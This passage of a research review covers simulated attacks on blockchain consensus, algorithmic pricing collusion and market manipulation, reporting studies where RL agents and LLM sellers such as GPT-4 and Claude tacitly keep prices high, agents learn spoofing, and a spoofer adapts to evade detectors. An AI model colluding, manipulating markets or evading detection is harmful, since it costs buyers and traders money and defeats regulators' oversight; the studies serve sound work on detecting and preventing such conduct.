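Security researchers often assume a "rushing adversary", an attacker who sees what the honest participants do before choosing its own move. The assumption is meant to be cautious, because a system that withstands this attacker should also withstand a less informed one. It causes no problems when there is only one selfish miner, but when Hou and colleagues added a second attacker, it produced a result that could not happen in reality.

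One attacker used the best strategy for a lone attacker, and the other was a learner with the same computing power. When each had 20% of the total computing power, the learner earned slightly less than 20% of the rewards. A real miner could avoid this loss by mining honestly, but in the simulator even an attacker that copied the honest strategy earned less than the honest miner, because it always had to move second.

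Hou and colleagues explain the problem with a small voting game. Players A, B and C each vote for 0 or 1, and C wins a prize equal to the number of votes for the more popular option. A votes at random. If B and C can see A's vote and B always votes the other way, C's prize is always 2. If A's vote is hidden, all three agree a quarter of the time, so C wins 3 then and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.25. C does worse when A's vote is visible because B can also see it and vote against it.

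This was an error in the simulator. The researchers fixed it by making the honest miner a separate player and letting a block appear only every fourth turn. These changes gave the attackers time to react without always making them move second. In the new simulator, the learner always did better than honest mining. Against a rival using the best strategy for a lone attacker, the learner also did better than that strategy did, so two attackers who both use it are not in equilibrium.

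With three learners, selfish mining no longer earned any of them more than honest mining would have, even though the researchers had biased the training towards attack by giving the agents a bonus for withholding blocks and starting them in the middle of attacks. In one run, a learner began to force ties more often, immediately lost rewards and went back to honest mining.

Hou and colleagues say that this suggests, but does not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium among three or more strategic miners. In that run, each learner had 17.33% of the computing power and would have attracted a third of the honest miners in a tie (*g* = 1/3). At that value of *g*, a lone pool using Eyal and Sirer's strategy would need 2/7 of the computing power, or 28.6%, to profit from it, so it is not surprising that miners of this size gave up attacking. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that in an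 earlier study's simulations, each attacker needed less computing power as the number of attackers grew. That study let attackers keep at most two secret blocks. SquirRL allowed longer secret branches, which makes its model more realistic but also makes its null result depend more on how well the agents learned.

### Two safe rules that are unsafe together

SquirRL's most original finding concerns Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget, a voting rule planned for Ethereum when it still relied on mining. Participants called validators put down a deposit and vote at regular intervals on a block called a checkpoint. If two checkpoints compete, validators should vote for the one on the longer branch. A checkpoint wins if it gets more than two-thirds of the votes. Validators who voted for it then gain on their deposits, while those who voted for its rival lose part of theirs. Other researchers had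 shown that honest voting was an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes.

Hou and colleagues gave one agent both mining power and votes in a simplified version of these rules. The agent learned to use selfish mining to trick honest validators into voting for the losing side:

1. It mines two checkpoints in secret, one after the other.
2. When the honest miners publish a rival checkpoint, it publishes its first one.
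3. It waits until the honest checkpoint has almost a third of the votes.
4. It publishes its second checkpoint, which makes its branch the longer one.
5. The remaining validators follow the rule and vote for the agent's first checkpoint, which wins, and everyone who voted for the honest one pays a penalty.

The attack raised the agent's share of the voting rewards by up to 30% over honest voting. Total income rose much less, because in this model miners earned about ten times as much from blocks as validators did from votes. But the penalties could drive honest validators away, which would make it easier for the attacker to gain more than a third of the votes and interfere with the log itself.

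The earlier proof was correct for voting alone, but it did not cover a voter who was also a miner and could change which branch was longer halfway through the vote. A tax designer faces the same difficulty when a new relief is harmless by itself but profitable when combined with an old one. Ethereum never deployed this combination of voting and mining, and it stopped using mining in 2022, so nobody has been able to try the attack in practice.

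### Later simulations

SquirRL assumed that every block pays the same. In practice fees vary, and they matter more over time because Bitcoin halves the number of new coins per block about every four years. In *WeRLman*, Bar-Zur, Abu-Hanna and colleagues added occasional payments with very large fees, which give miners more reason to compete for the blocks that contain them. They combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible future moves, similar to the one in DeepMind's Go programs. Li and colleagues list the resulting thresholds as 20%, 17% and 12% after three, four and five halvings.

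Sarenche and colleagues later showed that those thresholds were too low. WeRLman's simulator let the attacker know whether the next big fee was about to arrive before it chose its move, which no real miner can know. As with the rushing adversary, a small mistake about what the attacker knew and when had changed the result. Removing this foresight raised the threshold, though it stayed below the one for fixed rewards.

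Sarenche and colleagues then used records of real Bitcoin fees to build a more detailed simulator. They found that as fees replace new coins, the initial weeks of losses can shrink or disappear. They also solved a simpler model exactly. In that model, once the new coins had almost run out, a miner with 16% of the computing power, a share that some existing pools reach, could profit from the first day at *g* = 0.5.

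Bribery also lowers the threshold. The abstract of *Deep Bribe*, posted by the cryptographers' association IACR (2023), describes miners who follow the rules but break ties by choosing the more profitable branch. An attacker can bribe them to choose its branch by leaving some fees for them to collect. If half of the other miners behave this way, the threshold falls from 25% to 21%, and if three-quarters do, it falls to 19%.

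### Qubic's campaign on Monero

When Hou and colleagues published their work, they knew of no selfish mining on a real blockchain. In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain project that assigns outside tasks to its miners' computers, used those computers in a campaign against Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining.

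Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so they combined several sources. They ran their own Monero node for the last weeks of the campaign and asked public nodes for earlier blocks. They also queried Qubic's pool every five seconds for the block its miners were assigned to build on. Monero users who had been monitoring Qubic's network supplied a list of its blocks, and Qubic released keys each week that showed which rewards it had received. Lee and Kim had attributed 13,000 blocks to Qubic from a pattern in the data before they saw the users' list, which confirmed 12,989 of them.

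Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 Monero blocks observed up to mid-October, or 23.38%. Its share passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week, so it did not have the sustained majority it had claimed. It still disrupted the network. In quiet periods, an abandoned branch on Monero is almost always one block long. During the campaign, orphaned (discarded) blocks became more common, and the network more often had to discard several in a row, which is called a deep reorganisation.

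Eyal and Sirer's formula can be used to calculate *g*, the share of honest miners who would have had to side with Qubic in a tie. Solved for *g*, the threshold is *g* = (1 − 3*α*) / (1 − 2*α*), where *α* is the attacker's share of the computing power. For *α* = 0.2338 this gives 0.2986/0.5324, or about 0.56. Lee and Kim's weekly estimates of *g* were close to zero, apparently because Qubic's blocks reached other miners too late.

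The average covers a lot of variation. Lee and Kim used clusters of orphaned blocks to identify ten periods of sustained withholding, about 430 hours in all. The table compares Qubic's share of all blocks found, including orphans, with its share of the blocks that stayed in the log. The break-even values of *g* come from the formula.

| | Share of blocks found | *g* needed to break even | Share of surviving blocks |
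|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign | 23.38% | 0.56 | 22.44% |
| Ten withholding periods | 28.33% | 0.35 | 25.75% |
| Period 1 | 35.32% | 0 | 37.99% |
| Period 2 | 38.31% | 0 | 28.03% |
| Period 8 (the longest) | 26.05% | 0.46 | 22.88% |
| Period 10 | 23.84% | 0.54 | 19.09% |

In five of the ten periods, Qubic had more than a third of the computing power, enough to profit even at *g* = 0. Those five periods were short, and more than half of the surviving blocks in all ten periods came from period 8, when Qubic had well under a third.

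Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so an attacker can withhold blocks for a while and then mine honestly while the puzzle is still easier. Lee and Kim estimate that this gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks between the withholding periods, too few to make up for its losses. Over the withholding periods and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the about 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

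### What the simulations got right and what they left out

As in the models, Qubic held back blocks and released them to orphan other miners' work. This is weak evidence that simulations can predict what people will do, because the attack had been public for twelve years and Qubic was openly copying it. The models were more useful for predicting the payoff. With *α* = 28.33% and *g* near zero, Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that a selfish miner will get 24.6% of the surviving blocks during withholding. Qubic got 25.75%. Both shares are below the 28.33% expected from honest mining.

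A stress test with accurate numbers would therefore have shown that a miner of Qubic's average size would lose money by withholding blocks, and Monero's developers might have concluded that nobody would try. But Qubic had other reasons to do it. It sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token and pay bonuses to its miners, and the campaign brought it publicity. Lee and Kim also raise the possibility of a "Goldfinger attack", where the attacker gains by weakening the currency. Monero ended the period 1.0% below its starting price and Qubic's token 43.2% below, but these figures don't show whether the campaign helped the token, because nobody knows how its price would have moved otherwise.

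The simulated attackers were also more competent than Qubic. At least eleven times, Qubic's miners found two blocks that followed the same earlier block, so at least one of the two was bound to be wasted. Most of these cases fell within four days in August, and Lee and Kim suspect that poor coordination early in the campaign caused them. Qubic lost all 14 ties that Lee and Kim could score in period 2, when its share of the computing power was highest. It also kept changing its rule for releasing blocks, and during period 8 it often gave up a lead earlier than it would have under the standard strategy.

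Monero's users responded to the attack, unlike the honest miners in the models. They connected to Qubic's network, pieced together its secret blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages and changed the encryption several times after users reported breaking it. Eventually it left payments out of the data it shared so that outsiders could not rebuild a block in time. Eyal and Sirer had considered the users' defence in 2013 and expected pool managers to find ways around it. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the users' efforts reduced Qubic's rewards.

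A simulator could include opponents that learn to watch for withheld blocks and an attacker that makes mistakes at a realistic rate. Outside motives are harder to include because the tester would have to guess how much the attacker values publicity or a rival's collapse. To avoid guessing, the tester could have the agent maximise the disruption it causes for a given loss, rather than maximise its profit. Qubic lost about 460 blocks' worth of rewards over two and a half months.

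## Collusion between pricing and bidding agents

In tacit collusion, two or more sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so, and none of them breaks a rule. Buyers still pay more, which defeats the purpose of having sellers compete. Bidders can also collude tacitly against an auctioneer by keeping their bids low, and speculators can do so against other traders.

### The repeated pricing game

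Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the simulation that most later studies copy. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, and each customer buys one of the products or neither. If the sellers charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the first seller's share of the customers is

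e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1)

If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47 and each would earn 0.223. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. Two separate sellers would also prefer that both charge 1.93, but either could then earn 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66, leaving the other with 0.200. If the sellers meet repeatedly and the cut leads both to charge the competitive price of 1.47 for even one period afterwards, the seller that made the cut loses about 0.11 in that period, more than the 0.07 it gained.

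The profit gain measures how far the sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (*π* − *π*<sub>N</sub>) / (*π*<sub>M</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>)

Here *π* is the average profit per seller, *π*<sub>N</sub> is the profit in the one-period equilibrium, and *π*<sub>M</sub> is the profit under joint monopoly. The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Sellers who earned 0.32 each would have a profit gain of 0.85, or 85%.

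Both sellers were Q-learners that started with no information about demand. Each chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, based on both sellers' prices in the previous period. Each seller therefore had 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The sellers chose at random at first and experimented less and less over time. Profit one period ahead counted for 95% as much as profit today.

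Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation and found average profit gains between 70% and 90%. In the version they studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, by contrast, four or more human sellers almost never managed to collude. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original Fortran program into Python and again found gains of 70% to 90%, so a coding error in the original is unlikely to explain the result.

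### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone do not show collusion, since sellers might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested whether the sellers punished price cuts. After the two sellers' strategies had settled, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their starting levels over the next five to seven periods. For example, when both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would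 produce this further fall, while a mechanical return to the resting point would be unlikely to.

They also removed the conditions collusion depends on. Sellers without memory cannot punish a price cut, and sellers who ignore the future are not deterred by punishment. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price list alone would produce. It fell to 16%, also close to that level, when sellers gave little weight to future profits.

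### Collusion or a failure to learn

Three objections followed, about how long the sellers need, whether they are merely making a mistake, and whether the forced price cut tests enough.

*Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, objects that learning to collude takes far too long and requires too much coordination. With mid-range settings, Calvano's sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. The sellers also have to start at the same time and use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, even though either could earn more with another pricing rule. According to the paper, firms could hardly arrange all this without an explicit cartel agreement.

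The objection about time applies to Q-learning more than to pricing software in general. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market, and in some runs these algorithms learned collusive strategies much faster. In those runs each seller's strategy was also the best response to the other's.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by mistake* that apparent collusion can come from too little experimentation. Suppose two sellers without memory can each charge a high or a low price, and each updates its profit estimate only for the price it has just charged. If both happen to charge the low price at the same time, each forms a low estimate of what that price earns. Once both move to the high price and earn more, they keep charging it. Either seller could earn even more by undercutting the other, but it would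 discover this only by trying the low price again, and neither seller tries it if experimentation fades too soon.

In a simulated market with one period of memory, Abada and colleagues found that sellers cooperated less when their share of random moves fell only to 10% during training than when it fell to 0.1%. This does not prove that the cooperation was a mistake, because a rival that often moves at random would also make deliberate cooperation difficult. Their stronger evidence is that a more sophisticated learner, built from two neural networks, consistently earned more than the Q-learner it faced, so a profit-seeking firm would have reason to switch. They add that a firm's decision to keep an overly simple algorithm might be a sign of tacit collusion.

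Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, had already responded to earlier findings of this kind. They distinguished genuine collusion, where sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, from spurious collusion, where sellers keep prices high because they miss a chance to earn more by cutting them. They simulated sellers of identical products that cost 1 to make and that buyers would purchase at any price up to 2. Sellers that had no memory but experimented at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other researchers had found high prices in such markets when sellers started with exaggerated estimates of the profit from every price and tried a new price only after one earned less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues reproduced those high prices and found that they persisted even when sellers had no memory or barely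 valued future profit, so the collusion in these cases was spurious. When sellers experimented at random and remembered one period, prices were competitive if sellers placed little value on future profit. Prices rose as sellers valued it more, until they earned more than 80% of monopoly profit.

Evaluators can distinguish the two explanations by holding the rival's strategy fixed and calculating the seller's regret, which is how much it could gain by switching to the best possible alternative. If regret is close to zero, the seller has not overlooked a better strategy. If it is large, the high price persists because no seller has found the profitable way to undercut it. Forcing a one-period price cut is only a partial test because it tries one kind of alternative.

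*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) carried out the full calculation on 1,024 pairs of sellers trained in Calvano's market. The one-period price cut did not raise profit in 92% of pairs, much as before. But the best alternative strategy, which could keep adjusting to the rival's reactions, raised a seller's long-run profit by 17.5% on average. At least one seller could gain by switching in all but one pair.

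This conflicts with the original paper, which found that about half of its trained pairs were in equilibrium and that even a clever opponent could gain very little from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as covering only a single changed move, after which the seller returned to its learned strategy. Their own training also differed in that it ran for a fixed two million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000, rather than until the strategies settled. When they trained five pairs by Calvano's stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that the sellers had learned to avoid the obvious price cut and missed more profitable strategies.

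Other parts of the audit support the same conclusion. When the researchers forced a seller to *raise* its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had already conceded that this behaviour is puzzling, but noted that textbook punishment strategies also respond to any departure from the agreed price. More tellingly, 77% of the trained sellers soon undercut a scripted opponent that would have kept its price high for as long as they did. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano's sellers had also lost most of their profit gain when they met a new partner, but could rebuild part of it over tens of thousands more periods.

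The spacing of the available prices also mattered. With the same amount of training, replacing a list of 15 prices with a finer list of 200 lowered the price measure from 64% to 23%. A tester who uses a coarse list to save computing time could therefore exaggerate the danger.

However, low regret does not prove that the sellers are punishing each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a market where one seller commits to a fixed pattern of high prices and the other learns the best response. Prices stay high, and neither seller can gain by switching. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) replies that collusion requires both sellers to take part, and here the second is only competing as well as it can. He concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell the first seller from one that prices naively, and recommends regulating both.

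The distinction matters to someone testing market rules mainly because it helps predict whether high prices will last. Prices that depend on a mistake should fall when one seller buys better software, but genuine collusion could survive the upgrade.

### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a large class of learners eventually reach competitive prices in this kind of market. The only requirement is that a learner almost entirely stops using an action once some particular alternative would almost always have earned more.

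The proof works by elimination. The highest price on the list earns less than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both sellers eventually drop it. The next highest price then becomes a bad choice for the same reason. The sellers drop very low prices in a similar way, starting from the lowest. The remaining prices lie within two steps of the competitive price, where a step is the largest gap between neighbouring prices on the list.

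Several standard algorithms meet the requirement, and giving them a memory of past prices does not change the result. Q-learning does not meet it, because a Q-learner also counts the profits it expects later. It can learn to refuse a price cut that would be profitable today but lead to low profits afterwards. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limit of their theorem, since "sufficiently clever" agents will also be able to look ahead in this way. A market operator could make sellers use an algorithm that meets the requirement, but a patient seller would have a financial reason to evade that rule.

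It would not be enough to require only the weaker guarantee that a learner could not have earned noticeably more by charging any single price throughout. Nisan and Zerah show that two learners with this guarantee can still reach very high prices together.

### First-price and second-price auctions

In pricing games, the natural remedy for collusion is to change the sellers or their software. Auctions show more clearly how changing the rules can help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had Q-learners bid against each other repeatedly. The bidders learned to keep their bids well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

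The difference comes from whether a learner gains by bidding only slightly more than its rival. Suppose two bidders each value an item at $100 and bid in whole dollars, and one bids $20. In a first-price auction, the other does best to bid $21, for a profit of $79, because a bid of $60 would also win but earn only $40. This incentive lets both bidders return to low bids after a period of random experimentation. In a second-price auction, anyone who bids above $20 wins and pays $20, so a bid of $21 earns no more than a bid of $60. Nothing keeps bids low, and a bidder who then wants to beat $60 has to bid even higher.

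Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested a smaller fix: telling bidders, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. Google did the same when it moved its advertising auctions to first-price rules. A bidder with this information can work out what its other bids would have earned without trying them, and the auctions became more competitive.

Switching to second-price rules still carries a risk, because they can make a deliberate arrangement between bidders more stable. Suppose two bidders compete for an item worth 100. If one bids 100 and the other bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second gains nothing by outbidding the first, since it would have to pay 100. Simple learners that start from random bids are unlikely to find this pair of strategies, but two experienced companies might. A search that uses only Q-learners could therefore lead to a patch that stops one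 form of collusion but still allows another.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the design. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, plus notes it had written for itself. It did not receive the demand formula and could not send messages.

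The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperating with the other seller. The first warned against undermining profitability, while the second encouraged experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor would sell more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, and profits under the first were often close to the monopoly level.

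To find out why, the researchers searched the models' notes and found frequent concern about starting a price war, especially under the first prompt. They then rewound finished runs, replaced the notes with text expressing that concern, and let the model choose again, and its prices rose. This test is better evidence than the notes alone, because the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its price.

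Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% went above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Prompt wording affected prices for both models, but the claim that high prices appear under either wording did not hold for DeepSeek-V3.1.

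Garra then tried three patches. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Deducting a seller's expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to competitive and removed the significant difference between the prompts. Adding a third seller with random prices had the strongest effect. The experiments were small, but they suggest that changing what sellers earn, or whom they compete against, works better than warning them.

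### Unequal sellers and mixed markets

Most of these simulations give every seller the same software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mainly using the open-source reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They controlled patience by telling each model how far ahead to maximise profit, and access to data by limiting how much of its competitor's price history it could see.

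| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

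Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But the figure for unequal patience is about halfway between the results for two patient and two short-sighted sellers, so the short-sighted seller alone may explain the lower prices, without any added effect from the *difference* in patience. The result for price data is more relevant to policy because it supports the concern that sellers who share data find it easier to collude. The larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as two equals, with the larger one setting the price and the smaller one following.

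In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies has the same effect. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers had no gain because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

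Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets with Gemini, which set the highest opening price, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and markets with Claude, which cut its price when its rivals did, were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. When Gemini shared a market with Claude and DeepSeek, it earned less than they did because they priced slightly below it. A regulator who looked for the seller that raised prices first would miss the sellers that profited most.

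The two studies' results also differ for larger markets. Four identical sellers raised prices by only 11% in Keppo's experiment, while four copies of Claude or Gemini captured most of the monopoly gain in Lee's. The studies used different models, prompts and run lengths, and Lee's cheap models are far weaker than the best now available. A regulator cannot determine from either study how many competitors are enough to prevent collusion.

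The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market for identical products where the cheaper seller takes every customer, which makes collusion difficult. Models that chose a price every period using both sellers' full price history could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. When models with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt would miss these differences.

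### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations had become widely available by mid-2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had detailed price records for every station in the country but no list of which stations used the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

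A station that buys software may also have a better manager or a changing local market, either of which could raise its margin anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should depend less on conditions at any one station.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that the increase did not come simply from better demand forecasts. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28%, or 2.2 cents a litre, when both adopted, but did not change when only one did. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted.

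As in the simulations, high prices appeared only when both sellers used algorithms, and they took time to develop. But this does not show that the stations used anything like Calvano's Q-learners. Assad and colleagues did not know the exact algorithms. The product they describe in most detail, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, used neural networks trained on past sales and also took in weather and traffic data, and other companies sold competing products. Some neighbouring stations may have bought from the same supplier, whose design could have coordinated their prices without any trial-and-error learning.

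The year's delay also has several possible explanations. The software may have learned to collude, or station owners may have changed its settings after seeing how their neighbours reacted. Q-learning from scratch fits the delay poorly, because Calvano's sellers typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Even a station that changed its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 changes in a year.

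## Manipulation of trading venues and online marketplaces

Manipulation means profiting from other participants by creating a signal that changes what they believe or how they respond. Collusion doesn't have to mislead anyone. When petrol stations collude, for example, drivers can read the price on the sign but have nowhere cheaper to go.

A stress test can find manipulation only if the simulator contains participants who watch the market and respond to it. Clever trading doesn't depend on such a response. The learning agents that beat the equilibrium traders in simulated stock markets did so by choosing better prices. They had hardly anyone to mislead, because most of their rivals ignored the state of the market.

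### The order book and spoofing

Most electronic exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of every standing offer to buy or sell, with its price and quantity. An offer stays on the list until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Traders can usually see the total quantity offered or sought at each price, but not who placed the offers. Many treat a large quantity of buy offers as a sign that the price will rise.

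Spoofing exploits trading programs' habit of treating orders in the book as a sign of demand. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares, the highest bid is $10.00, and buy and sell orders are roughly balanced. The trader places a bid for 20,000 shares at $9.98. Programs that track the book respond to the apparent demand by raising their own bids to $10.05. The trader sells them the 1,000 shares and cancels the large order. This earns $50 more than selling at $10.00 would have, and the buyers lose that money when the price falls back. The trader risks having to buy up to 20,000 unwanted shares if somebody sells heavily before the order is canceled.

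The exchange's software accepts every step of spoofing, so spoofing exploits the trading rules, although American law forbids it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the US futures regulator, the CFTC, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them with a record $920 million settlement. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), a 2015 study by Wang used data from real markets and found that spoofing was profitable, destabilising and more likely when trading was busy.

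### Models with manipulation built in

Some simulations include manipulation among the agent's available moves and test when it benefits the agent. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants to build a portfolio of two contracts while prices are rising. Each square on a small grid represents a combination of holdings, and honest buying or selling moves the trader one square. One square is blocked because nobody is selling the contract the trader wants, and a spoofing move shifts the block elsewhere.

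Because the researchers had specified what every move does, they could calculate the best move in each square without trial and error. Spoofing was among the best moves in most squares. From one such square, a spoofer reached the target in two moves, while an honest trader needed four. Raising the cost of every spoofing move to 4.53, compared with 1 for an ordinary trade, made honest trading optimal in every square. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it remained optimal in some squares even when it shifted the block only 10% of the time.

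They repeated the exercise for pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to detect large hidden orders. Pinging is controversial but was not considered illegal. A higher transaction cost removed it too.

This study can compare remedies for spoofing that is assumed to work. It can't show that a trader looking for profit would discover spoofing, because the researchers supplied both the move and its effect. They also chose a grid where manipulation would be profitable and acknowledged that it might not be in others. The model applies the fine to every spoofing move, as if the regulator always caught the offender. If the regulator caught one in ten moves, the fine would have to be about ten times as large to deter the same trader.

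Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman also started from a known form of spoofing, but asked whether a spoofer could hide it. As Byrd describes the work, one neural network learned to disguise spoofing as market making, while another learned to detect the disguised spoofing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the spoofer could adapt to evade each improved detector, but that the disguised orders were less effective at moving the price. A detector may therefore reduce the harm from spoofing even if a spoofer can evade it.

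### Agents that arrive at manipulation through profit

Byrd gave a learning agent only ordinary trading actions. It could buy at the current price, offer to buy slightly below it, refresh or cancel its open offers, sell what it held, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, but only ten of them, modelled on high-frequency firms, used the order book to predict prices. Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer and simulated 1,160 trading days. Those ten traders lost money to the spoofer. The others did slightly better than they had without it, apparently because the ten had been profiting from them and no longer could. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with the learning agent, which found that spoofing was its most profitable strategy.

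This is better evidence of discovery than the grid model, though the moves available to the agent helped it. Before training, Byrd had checked that both an honest strategy and a spoofing strategy could make money with these moves, and they included the option to refresh an unfilled offer, which a spoofer needs to keep its fake bids near the top of the book. The agent still had to work out the sequence and learn that it was profitable.

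Byrd's remedy changes how the agent is trained and leaves the market's rules alone. A neural network estimates how much the agent's recent conduct looks like spoofing, having learned from sequences of 20 actions by the hand-written spoofer and the other traders. Training multiplies the agent's profit by one minus that estimate, so a $100 profit counts as $10 when the estimate is 0.9. The agent stayed profitable and gave up spoofing that would have earned more. However, the detector learned what spoofing looks like from a single spoofer, and the training still rewards any manipulation the detector misses.

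Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, left the agent even less to work with. It could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, at each of 800 moments. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable list of 800 choices. It started with 10,000 random lists, ran each through a simulated market of 900 traders, kept the 400 that earned most, and made new lists by combining and randomly altering those. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations, the best list followed a clear plan:

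1. It bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up.
2. It then bought much less, while traders who follow trends kept pushing the price higher.
3. It sold to them at prices well above what it had paid.

Nothing in the action space referred to manipulation, so here manipulation emerged from the search, though the simulated traders made it easy. Each trader's weight on the recent trend was drawn from between 0 and 100, and its weight on the share's underlying value from between 0 and 1, so most of them expected any rise to continue. They also behaved identically in every simulation unless the agent's trades changed the price, so the algorithm could tailor its list of actions to one set of traders on one day. Mizuta ran the whole search only once and argues that a single success is enough to show that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would happen.

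The comparison run is the most useful part of the study for testers. Trading firms usually evaluate a strategy by replaying historical prices, which the agent's own trades can't change. When Mizuta fixed prices this way, the algorithm just bought shares priced below their underlying value. A firm that trains its software on historical prices is therefore unlikely to teach it manipulation by accident, but a tester who relies on the same data won't find manipulation, however long the search runs.

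Manipulation can also target published financial benchmarks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate one, misleading others about market conditions.

### Speculators that plan a bubble

In these studies a single agent learned to manipulate a crowd. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied what happens when several agents learn at once. In their first model, presented in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2023), speculators receive private information about an asset's value and choose how much to trade on it. If they all trade aggressively, the price quickly reflects what they know and little profit is left. When Q-learning algorithms took the speculators' place, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing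 speculators would.

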